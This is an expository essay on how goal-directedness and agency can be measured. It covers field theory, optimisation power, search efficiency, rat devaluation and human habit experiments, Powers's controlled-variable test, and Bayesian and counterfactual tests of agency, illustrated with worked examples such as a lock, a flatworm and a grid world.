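Under the theory, experimenters can look for the field that directs an animal's behaviour. Dung beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in straight lines, which keeps other beetles from stealing them. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted the beetles with small shields that hid the night sky. These beetles lost their way, while others that could see the Milky Way kept a straight course. A less obvious field moves caribou herds in the Arctic, where mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single animal. The herds drift towards places where the mosquitoes are less dense. In both examples the animals move away from something. Lee and McShea's measures cover only goals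 that attract, so they would need changing to apply to a caribou fleeing mosquitoes.

Babcock and McShea count many things as fields, perhaps too many. Their examples include the sloping bank of a lake, because it directs rain into the water, and a person's wants and intentions. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) concludes that most of the causes biologists have proposed for long-term evolutionary trends imply goal-directedness. To the charge that the concept of a field is too permissive, Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a mechanism is no stricter, and nobody wants to abandon it. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of the theory, objects that it treats living things like artefacts, as by-products of their relations to fields.

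The ball in the bowl is also a field-guided system. If syrup in the bowl stops it from overshooting, it moves straight to the bottom from wherever it starts. Every move is good and every path is as short as possible, so persistence and plasticity are both 1. Without friction, the ball would roll through the bottom and up the other side, and over a long recording half of its moves would lead away from the bottom. Its persistence would then be 0, unless the observer stopped recording when the ball first reached the bottom, in which case it would be 1.

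How gravity is treated matters even more. If gravity is the field that guides the ball, the chance baseline has to leave it out, and the ball scores 1. If gravity is part of the surroundings, like the rim of a dish, the ball can only go down, so *R* is 1 and persistence is undefined. Someone therefore has to decide which forces count as guidance and which as surroundings before the formula can be used.

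Lee and McShea intend their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, so the ball does not refute them. Babcock and McShea go further and accept that the ball is goal-directed, though only minimally because it is so simple. But neither formula includes simplicity. Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish agency from goal-directedness, and their chapter *Agency as Internal Control* proposes a scale of agency based on how many fields a system has inside it and how deeply they are nested. This scale could rank a person far above a marble, but an investigator would have to look inside the system rather than rely on a record of its movements.

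### Optimisation power

Another approach ignores the path and asks how unlikely the result was. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. The observer counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred and divides by the total number. If this share is *s*, optimisation power is

−log₂ *s*,

measured in bits. An outcome in the best half earns at least 1 bit, and one that only a millionth of the alternatives can match earns about 20. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since random typing would produce a play as good as Shakespeare's far less than once in a trillion attempts.

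Counting outcomes works only when there are finitely many and they are equally likely by chance. Otherwise the observer needs a probability for each. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution for this, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A person who stands in front of a closing door gets little credit for keeping it open if, under the default, the door would have stuck open anyway.

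The ball in the bowl scores well here too. If the bowl is 30 centimetres across and the ball comes to rest within a millimetre of the centre, the target covers one part in 22,500 of the bowl's area, seen from above, and the ball scores 14.5 bits. If the observer measures with a better ruler and finds that the ball is within a tenth of a millimetre, the score rises to 21.1 bits, although the ball is in the same place.

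Yudkowsky's partial answer is that we need not suppose a coin that always lands heads wants to do so, because "the coin always comes up heads" is a simpler description. Describing a system as optimising is useful when an observer can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. The case for purpose therefore depends on prediction, as it does in later measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, and the number of bits alone is not enough to establish it.

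Readers of the post raised other objections. One imagined two climbers who each reach the highest point of different landscapes. One landscape has a single hill, so walking uphill is enough. The other has many, and a climber who only walks uphill will probably get stuck on a minor peak. If the landscapes are the same size, both climbers get the same score. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring how small a target the climber hit, and that the difficulty of hitting it depends on the search method. Another reader pointed out that a high score can be evidence *against* an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that none was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

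### Search efficiency

Optimisation power leaves out effort. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, build their measure on effort and offer it as a measure of intelligence in anything from a cell to a person. They first specify a problem space: the states a system can be in, the moves between them and their costs, the moves that are physically impossible, a ranking of the states, and how far ahead the system's present actions take account of. Search efficiency is then

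*K* = log₁₀(*τ*blind/*τ*agent),

where *τ*blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves and *τ*agent is the system's own average cost. The cost may be in steps, seconds or units of energy. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means a tenfold saving. Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that the random searcher must face the same constraints and costs as the system, and they warn that *K* is only as good as the random searcher chosen for comparison.

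A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, and one opens it. Suppose a thief tests one dial at a time by pulling on the lock, and feels the dial give slightly only at the right digit. She needs 5.5 pulls per dial on average, or 22 in all. A second thief can't feel this and tries the combinations in order, which takes about 5,000 pulls on average. A third tries combinations at random and forgets which ones he has tried, so he needs 10,000 on average.

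| Thief | Average pulls | Optimisation power | *K* against a forgetful searcher | *K* against a searcher that never repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels each dial | 22 | 13.3 bits | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Tries combinations in order | 5,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.30 | 0 |
| Tries combinations at random | 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0 | −0.30 |

All three open the lock, so they have the same optimisation power. Their search efficiency differs, but the forgetful thief does exactly as well as chance if the blind searcher has no memory, and worse than chance if it has one.

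The other score depends on how the observer describes and ranks the outcomes. If the observer distinguishes only "open" from "shut" and treats them as equally likely, opening the lock scores 1 bit instead of 13.3. Suppose instead that the thief gives up with three dials right. If only an open lock has any value, every combination is at least as good as hers, so she scores 0. If each correct dial counts as progress, only 37 combinations are at least as good, so she scores 8.1 bits.

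An unnoticed fact about the lock can also affect both scores. If the lock is worn and opens whenever each dial is within one digit of the right one, 81 combinations open it, and optimisation power drops to 6.9 bits. A forgetful searcher now needs about 123 pulls and the first thief about 15, so her *K* falls from 2.66 to 0.91, even though she opens the lock faster than before.

Neither measure distinguishes how much an agent wants to reach a goal from how able it is to reach it. A locksmith who opens the lock out of boredom will score higher than an owner who is desperate to open it but has forgotten the combination.

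### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply *K* to the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in roughly 100 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba crawling at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, by squaring the distance and dividing by a coefficient for random crawling, which experiments put at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The amoeba following the signal is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a *K* between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another standard formula halves the estimated time for random crawling and lowers *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00.

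The size of the dish can have a much larger effect than this shift, which they describe as modest. On an unbounded line, the average time for a random walker to reach a given point is infinite, because some walkers wander off for extremely long periods. Any finite estimate assumes that something stops them. The formula with the halved time is exact for an amoeba in a narrow channel with a wall right behind its starting point. If the wall is instead a millimetre from the food, a blind amoeba starting from the same place takes 19 times as long on average, and *K* rises to about 3.2, even though the real amoeba crawls straight to the food and never comes near the wall.

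Their other case is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, that can regrow its head. Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported in 2019 that barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83 per cent of the worms within three days. The worms stayed in the solution and by day 37 had grown new heads that tolerated it. Worms moved to fresh water for 30 days lost this tolerance. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences differed in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones.

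Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They imagine 100,000 stem cells, each trying one new combination every 30 hours, and calculate that the cells would need 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try every combination. The worm needed 37 days, so *K* is about 21.

They call this estimate conservative because the true number of relevant genes may be larger. But nobody has measured how many genes have to change, and the score depends almost entirely on that number. Repeating their calculation with other assumptions gives:

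| Genes that must change | Time to try every combination | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2,700 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 of 2,700 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 of 2,700 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 10 of 138,026 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ years | 38 |

If two genes are enough, the worm does barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one in every million combinations works, *K* falls by six points. *K* fell for the same reason with the worn lock, but by less.

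The blind searcher is an especially weak baseline here because it gains nothing from a combination that is nearly right. Suppose each correct change helps a little on its own, and a searcher can keep each improvement and share it among all its cells. The 100,000 cells could then test all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round and find the ten they need in ten rounds, or 12.5 days. The worm's *K* is about −0.5 when measured against that searcher. To choose between the two comparisons, a biologist would have to test whether one correct change makes a worm's head any more tolerant of barium.

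## Tests that change the outcome or its value

A rat that presses a lever because it wants food and a rat that presses it out of habit may leave identical records, so no score computed from the record can tell them apart. Experimenters tell them apart by making the rat stop wanting the food or by stopping the lever from delivering it. A rat that presses to get food should press less after either change.

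Researchers who study animal learning use both changes to distinguish goal-directed acts from habits. They call an act goal-directed if it is sensitive to the value of its outcome and to the link between the act and the outcome. A habit is an act that a situation triggers because the act has led to a good outcome there before, whatever it leads to now.

### Spoiling the food

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made rats dislike a food that they had learned to work for, and then gave them back the lever. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the design, which had three phases:

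| Phase | Paired group | Unpaired group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hungry rats press a lever and receive sucrose pellets | The same |
| Devaluation | Rats eat pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride makes them ill | Rats receive the pellets and the illness at separate times |
| Test | Rats can press the lever, but no pellets arrive | The same |

After several pairings, the paired rats ate fewer pellets than the unpaired rats. In the test, they also pressed the lever less.

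The argument depends on withholding pellets during the test. If pressing had still delivered them, the paired rats could have learned during the test to stop, because each press would have brought food they disliked. Without pellets, they could rely only on two lessons learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. To press less than the other group, they had to combine these lessons, so they must have retained some link between the lever and that particular food. This is evidence for the kind of inner state Okasha looks for, one that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

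The unpaired rats had been just as ill as the paired rats, so illness alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. Both groups press less as the test goes on because no food comes, so only that difference counts as evidence.

Later experiments follow much the same routine. In *Stimulus control of habits*, each rat spent 30 minutes with 15 grams of sucrose pellets and then immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which made it ill, or harmless salt solution. The experimenters repeated this over three days. After the test without pellets, they ran another session with pellets to confirm that the rats that had been ill would work less for them, and counted the pellets left uneaten. Without that check, they couldn't rule out that a rat kept pressing during the test because it still liked the food.

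A rat that has been ill after eating a food may not know that it dislikes the food. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, for a sucrose solution. Half the rats pulled first and half pressed first. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately after their only session with sucrose. The other eight were injected six hours later, a delay that earlier experiments had shown did not reduce sucrose's appeal. In a half-hour test without sucrose the next day, the immediately injected rats performed the second act less than the others did, but the first act just as much.

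The first act looks like a habit by the value criterion. But in a follow-up experiment, all the rats were ill straight after training, and half of them tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the first act less. Apparently, they had to learn that the sucrose now tasted bad before this could affect an act some way removed from drinking it. An animal that fails the test may therefore be pursuing a goal without yet knowing that the goal has lost its value.

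Tasting the sucrose again made no difference to the second act. Balleine and colleagues attribute that act's decline to a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction to signals of food rather than a judgement about what an act will produce. If they are right, this raises the opposite problem, because an act performed very close to the food can decline after devaluation without being fully goal-directed.

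### Breaking the link

The other criterion calls for a different manipulation, contingency degradation, which leaves the reward as attractive as ever but changes whether the act helps to get it. Psychologists express the strength of the link as

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome given the act) − *P*(outcome without the act).

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers a key to press for coins. During training, pressing earned coins with a probability of 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing, so Δ*P* was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing earned them with a probability of 0.9, so Δ*P* was −0.3. The volunteers could press once a second, so in a two-minute block of the test, someone who pressed every second could expect about 72 rewards and someone who never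 pressed about 108.

Pressing has the same result as before, so a volunteer who presses every second will never discover the free coins. Unchanged behaviour might therefore come from habit or from missing information, as with the rats that had not tasted the sucrose again. Molinero and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by telling people beforehand that rewards could arrive without a press.

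An animal can also meet one criterion and not the other. Damage to parts of the hippocampal region can make a rat insensitive to a broken link between its action and the outcome while leaving it sensitive to spoiled food. A single score for goal-directedness would not show that difference.

### From action to habit

With enough practice, rats often stop responding to devaluation and keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat. But the number of repetitions does not determine when this happens, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021). Rats that can press freely during long sessions may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When Bouton's group let rats earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

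Dickinson had argued that a habit develops when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it does and how much it gets. A rat that presses at a steady, high rate receives food at a steady rate and seldom finds out how much food it would lose by pressing less. Bouton instead attributes habits to reduced attention, reasoning that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing when the reward is fully predictable. His rats had earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. When his group let one set of rats earn a pellet in every tone, while keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal, those rats formed a habit and the half-rewarded rats did not.

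The habit in the fully rewarded group is hard to explain with the simplest version of Dickinson's account. Those rats pressed and were fed during the tone and rarely did either outside it, so the connection between pressing and food remained. But predictability alone cannot explain the results either, because when the signal to press was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether the rats earned a pellet every time or half the time.

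Habits are also reversible. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make pressing sensitive to the value of the food again, which suggests that habit learning suppresses goal-direction without erasing it. A devaluation test's result therefore applies to an animal in a particular place at a particular stage of training.

Devaluation also doesn't usually give a yes-or-no result. Dickinson found in 1985 that rats press less for spoiled food but do not stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, explains this by supposing that a goal-directed process and a habitual one can guide the same act at once. The remaining presses would then measure the strength of the habit. They could equally mean that the rats still wanted the food to some extent, and experiments with people have had the same ambiguity.

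### Overtraining in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same result in people as in rats. Volunteers learned to press keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate their fill of one. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

Others could not repeat this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. A multi-site study led by Eva Pool found that people cut back about equally after short and long training. A team led by Rani Gera found the same. They tested volunteers in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, in case the stress of scanning had encouraged habits in the earlier result.

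Pool and Gera found that most people in both training groups barely adjusted their pressing, and concluded that the task created habits so effectively that one day was enough. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of the volunteers still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it immediately and could save it for later. Volunteers may also have thought that a bigger pile counted as a better performance, or pressed because there was nothing else to do.

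To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food and devalued one outcome by making it cost the volunteer money. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training again had no effect, but this time most people responded in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who looked habitual, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The team then reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies and found a similar link between habitual responding and weaker devaluation. Habits formed in one day are therefore a poor explanation of those results.

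Breaking the link between response and outcome has not revealed an overtraining effect either. In the first experiment by Molinero and colleagues, 50 students practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. When pressing became counterproductive, the rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the well-practised response and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The data were about seven times more likely under no effect than under the predicted effect, and two further experiments also found no sign of it.

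The students split into two groups, which these averages do not show. Their pressing rate averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum of about 0.49 for a rate between 0 and 1 with that average. Most students must therefore have either nearly stopped or pressed almost every second. Their estimates of whether pressing helped or hindered also varied widely, so some of those who kept pressing may not have noticed the change.

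People clearly have habits outside the laboratory. Butterfill cites a study in a cinema, where people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others, even when it was stale and they disliked it. One explanation for the laboratory failures is that people with time to think can override a habit. When experimenters forced volunteers to respond very quickly, habitual responses appeared, but the same volunteers behaved in a goal-directed way when given longer. The unhurried tests may therefore miss habits that did form, but they give no good evidence that more practice makes people less sensitive to outcomes.

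### The test for the controlled variable

An experimenter has to know what outcome an animal is working for before spoiling it. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), by the control theorist William Powers, describes a way to find out, called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses what the system is holding steady, works out how far a disturbance would shift it if nothing opposed the disturbance, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable shifts that far, the guess is wrong. If it shifts much less, the experimenter looks for the action that opposed the disturbance, then checks that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

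Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one free end and the experimenter holds the other, above a table with a dot on it. The volunteer's secret task is to keep the knot over the dot. Suppose the bands are equally stretchy and the experimenter pulls 10 centimetres to the left. If the volunteer kept still, the knot would move 5 centimetres. If the volunteer pulls 9 centimetres to the right, the knot moves only half a centimetre, so the volunteer has cancelled nine-tenths of the disturbance.

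The volunteer is keeping the knot over the dot, but an onlooker would probably think the task is to mirror the experimenter's hand, because the volunteer's hand does mirror it and moves much more than the knot. The experimenter can test this by sliding the dot along the table while keeping his own hand still. If the volunteer is mirroring him, the volunteer's hand will stay still too, but if the task is to keep the knot over the dot, it will move to follow the dot.

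A thermostat passes because the heated room described earlier cools by only one degree when the outside temperature drops by ten, and covering the sensor so that it stays warm stops the correction. The result for the ball in the bowl is less clear, because the expected shift, like the chance baseline, depends on how the investigator treats gravity. The last step is more helpful, because the ball has no sensor to cover.

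Powers's procedure suits goals of keeping something as it is. It is harder to apply to a goal that a system reaches once and then leaves, such as a turtle laying her eggs, and it does not show whether the system would give up the goal if it stopped being worth having.

### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind the link criterion to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

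Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.70. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

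| *p* (moves as chosen) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should go right in the original set-up, left if only one number changes, and right if both do. A mouse that always goes right because of a stiff leg behaves the same way in the first and last cases. Watching the original set-up for a year would therefore not distinguish the two mice, and neither would an experiment that changed both numbers together.

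The mouse also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore test for agency using only lasting changes, which the mouse can learn about over repeated trials, and not a change on a single trial after its way of choosing has settled. They add a variable for each mechanism to the usual diagram of causes and effects: one for how the ice works, one for where the cheese tends to be and one for how the mouse chooses. The mouse is an agent if changes in the first two cause changes in the last. They also give algorithms that, under suitable assumptions, use the results of many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

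Experiments of this kind can narrow down a goal as well as detect one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that a mouse heading for cheese could have any of several goals. It may want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or to secure it for later, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the piece, delay the meal or feed the mouse beforehand, and each change rules out some of these goals. Goals that would lead to the same behaviour under every change tried so far remain indistinguishable, and there is no limit to how finely goals can be divided.

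### Thermostats, habits and people who carry on

The thermostat that passes Powers's test fails this one. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is fixed. By the same reasoning, a trained system would count as an agent by itself if it changed its behaviour when told about the new environment, without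 retraining.

Turning a thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15 switches the heater off at once, but this does not show sensitivity to value, because the owner has replaced the goal. The thermostat has no way to discover that 20 degrees has become a bad temperature. Adams and Dickinson did not directly change whatever controlled their rats' lever-pressing. They gave the rats an experience of the food while the lever was absent, and the rats connected that experience to pressing the lever.

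The tests divide differently over habits. By Dickinson's criterion, a rat that keeps pressing for spoiled pellets when none arrive does not count as goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn over repeated trials until its behaviour settles. If every press kept delivering a disgusting pellet, the habitual rat would probably stop too, and would then be an agent by their definition. The rat resembles a frozen policy during a single test session but the training process over several weeks, so the verdict depends on how much new learning the investigator allows after the change.

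People sometimes persist with a goal too long without acting from habit. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, studied this with a game in which players collected sets of seven matching tokens (cats, hats or cars). In each round a player chose which kind to try for, and each complete set earned ten points. For 30 rounds at a time, one kind was easier to get than the others, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.2 in the most unequal version. Then the odds changed, and a player with a nearly complete set of cats might find that hats were now easier to get. Players kept their tokens when they switched, so switching did not waste earlier effort.

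Some persistence makes sense in this game. A player who needs one more cat, with a 0.2 chance of getting one each round, can expect to wait five rounds, while a full set of seven hats at a 0.8 chance takes 8.75 rounds on average. If she needs two more cats, the expected wait is ten rounds, so she would score sooner with hats. Aenugu and O'Doherty allowed for this by comparing people with a simulated player that always chose the set it expected to finish soonest. People still favoured the set they had made the most progress on. The model that best fitted their choices gave each goal a "momentum", a value that builds up with progress and fades slowly after progress stalls.

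These players responded to consequences, choosing the easier set more often when the difference in the odds was larger. A complete set was worth as much as before, but the link between choosing and receiving had weakened. The players partly met the link criterion, adjusting in the right direction but by too little.

A harder case is a student who finishes a law degree after losing all wish to be a lawyer. She fails the value criterion if the goal is a legal career. Yet she finds another library when hers closes, and she would stop attending lectures if the university told her that they no longer counted towards the degree. A stimulus-driven habit explains neither behaviour. An investigator could say that finishing the degree has itself become her goal, but would need separate evidence of what she now values, like the uneaten pellets in the rat's case. Without such evidence, the same reasoning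 would imply that every rat that presses a lever out of habit values pressing it. For example, the investigator could ask whether she would take the degree certificate without doing the remaining work.

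## Purpose as the description that predicts best

An observer who expects the law student to find another library when hers closes will probably be right, even without knowing anything about her brain. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. On this view, an investigator can test for purpose by comparing predictions, without settling what form the goal takes inside the system.

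### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and the observer has to use the physical stance.

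An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The prediction may only narrow the options. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and a competent player will probably make one of them.

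Dennett argues that the intentional stance is justified only where it adds predictive power. This is his answer to the objection that the strategy works on anything. For example, someone could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

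The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a harder case. Martians who could track every particle on Earth would predict human movements without treating anyone as an agent, so to them people would be no different from lecterns. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless other ways he could have placed the order with the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

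This reply changes the criterion slightly. The Martians gain no predictions from the intentional stance, so the pattern must make the broker's goal real, whether or not a particular observer needs it. Under Dennett's (1991) definition in *Real Patterns*, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody ever finds that description.

His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots that form vertical bars, with some dots the wrong colour. A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of corrections takes about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. If a quarter are wrong, the corrections take about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the corrections take all 900 bits and no pattern is left.

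A goal can make a description much shorter. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these squares. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every square hundreds of thousands of times, or by looking for a good chess move. The second method is far quicker but will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray squares may break the machine.

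Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simple but with many errors and the other complicated but with few. Both could get rich by betting on their predictions. To say which description is better, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description.

### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to make that comparison between two families of models, devices and agents, leaving out the design stance. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output based on what has happened so far. An agent is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it.

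Within each family, every model has a weight that reflects how plausible it is beforehand. The observer calculates how probable the recorded behaviour is under each model and takes the weighted average. If *M*d is the average for devices, *M*g is the average for agents and the two families start out equally likely, then

*P*(agent given the behaviour) = *M*g/(*M*d + *M*g).

The averaging penalises flexible families. A family that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many behaviours, so it assigns little to the one that occurred.

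Orseau and colleagues first discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that would not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict the whole path, so the device description is better.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because a rule to start heating when the room is below the set temperature is about as simple as a goal of keeping the room near that temperature. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that an animal is different because it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal what these cases have in common. An ordinary thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so there is little behaviour for its goal to unify. Dennett imagines a more elaborate thermostat that also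 checks whether the occupants are shivering and buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. A list of its responses would be much longer, but its goal could be stated almost as briefly as before.

The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that the network wants to win takes only a few words. Kenton and colleagues would not count the finished network as an agent by itself, because their criterion, unlike the comparison of descriptions, depends on what the network would do under other rules.

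### Ten steps towards a balloon

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. Each of the 24 combinations of these, called contexts, has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and knows the whole map. It takes a best move with probability 1 − *ε*, where the error rate *ε* is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1.

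Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight towards one balloon and stops just short of it, and each step was the only best move. For an agent with that goal, the probability of ten correct moves is (1 − *ε*)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all error rates. Each of the four goals has a weight of 1/4, and the other three can only add to the total, so the agent family gives the path a probability of at least (1/4)(1/11), or about 0.023.

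If the square ahead was always empty and the triangle was already facing the right way, all ten moves belong to one context. Averaging over every possible set of probabilities for the four moves gives the ten moves a probability of 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1716, or 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 0.023/(0.023 + 0.0035), or 0.87.

A toy car with locked wheels could leave the same track. The track gets a high probability of an agent because the device family has to learn which of four moves this context produces, whereas the agent family already contains a goal that predicts the right one. Suppose the observer adds a device that keeps moving in the same direction, with an unknown error rate, and gives it a quarter of the device family's weight. That device predicts the path as well as the agent does, so the probability of an agent drops to about 0.47.

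An equally efficient route can instead make the triangle look like a device. If the balloon is diagonally across an open floor, the triangle can alternate between stepping up and stepping right. Every step is a best move, but the other direction would have been just as good, so the agent model gives each step a probability of at most one half. The alternation is more regular than the goal requires. The device model can learn that up follows right and right follows up, so it predicts the steps better. After ten such steps, counting only that balloon, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.07.

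### What happened on the grid

Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along paths of their own choosing and obtained these results:

| Path | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | About 4 in a billion |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | More than 0.9999 |
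| Changes goal midway and heads for the green balloon | Almost 1 if the model allows changes of goal |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon still counts as agency because that balloon is hard to reach, and a device reacting to one square at a time would be unlikely to get there. The wall-follower is more debatable. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that a person might say it wants to avoid walls, but the agent family included only the four balloons as goals, so the calculation did not test wall avoidance as a goal.

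For the path that changes direction, they used a model in which the agent switches goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so switches become less likely as the path goes on. Under this model, the device description has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. If the model instead gives the agent a single fixed goal, their figures imply that the agent description has a probability of about one in a trillion. Whether the same path is classed as an agent's or a device's therefore depends on whether the observer's model lets agents switch goals.

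The random path shows a limit of comparing only two families. The device description has a probability of 0.92, but it is a poor description, because a model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would have made the path about 20 times as probable as the device family did. The comparison shows which family did better, but not how much either improved on chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is designed to measure that improvement.

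### An agent disguised as a device

These results depend on two small families that Orseau and colleagues chose by hand. The researchers also consider a much larger device family, which includes every rule that a computer program can express. A rule whose program is *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so shorter programs count for more. This weighting is a version of the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Given enough data, an observer who uses it will predict almost as well as the best program in the family, although no computer can carry out the full calculation.

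However, the device family also contains an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can therefore be rewritten as a device made of the interpreter plus the goal. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, the device family gives any behaviour at least 2^−*c* times the probability that the agent family gives it. With equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent can never exceed 2^*c*/(2^*c* + 1), however long the observer watches.

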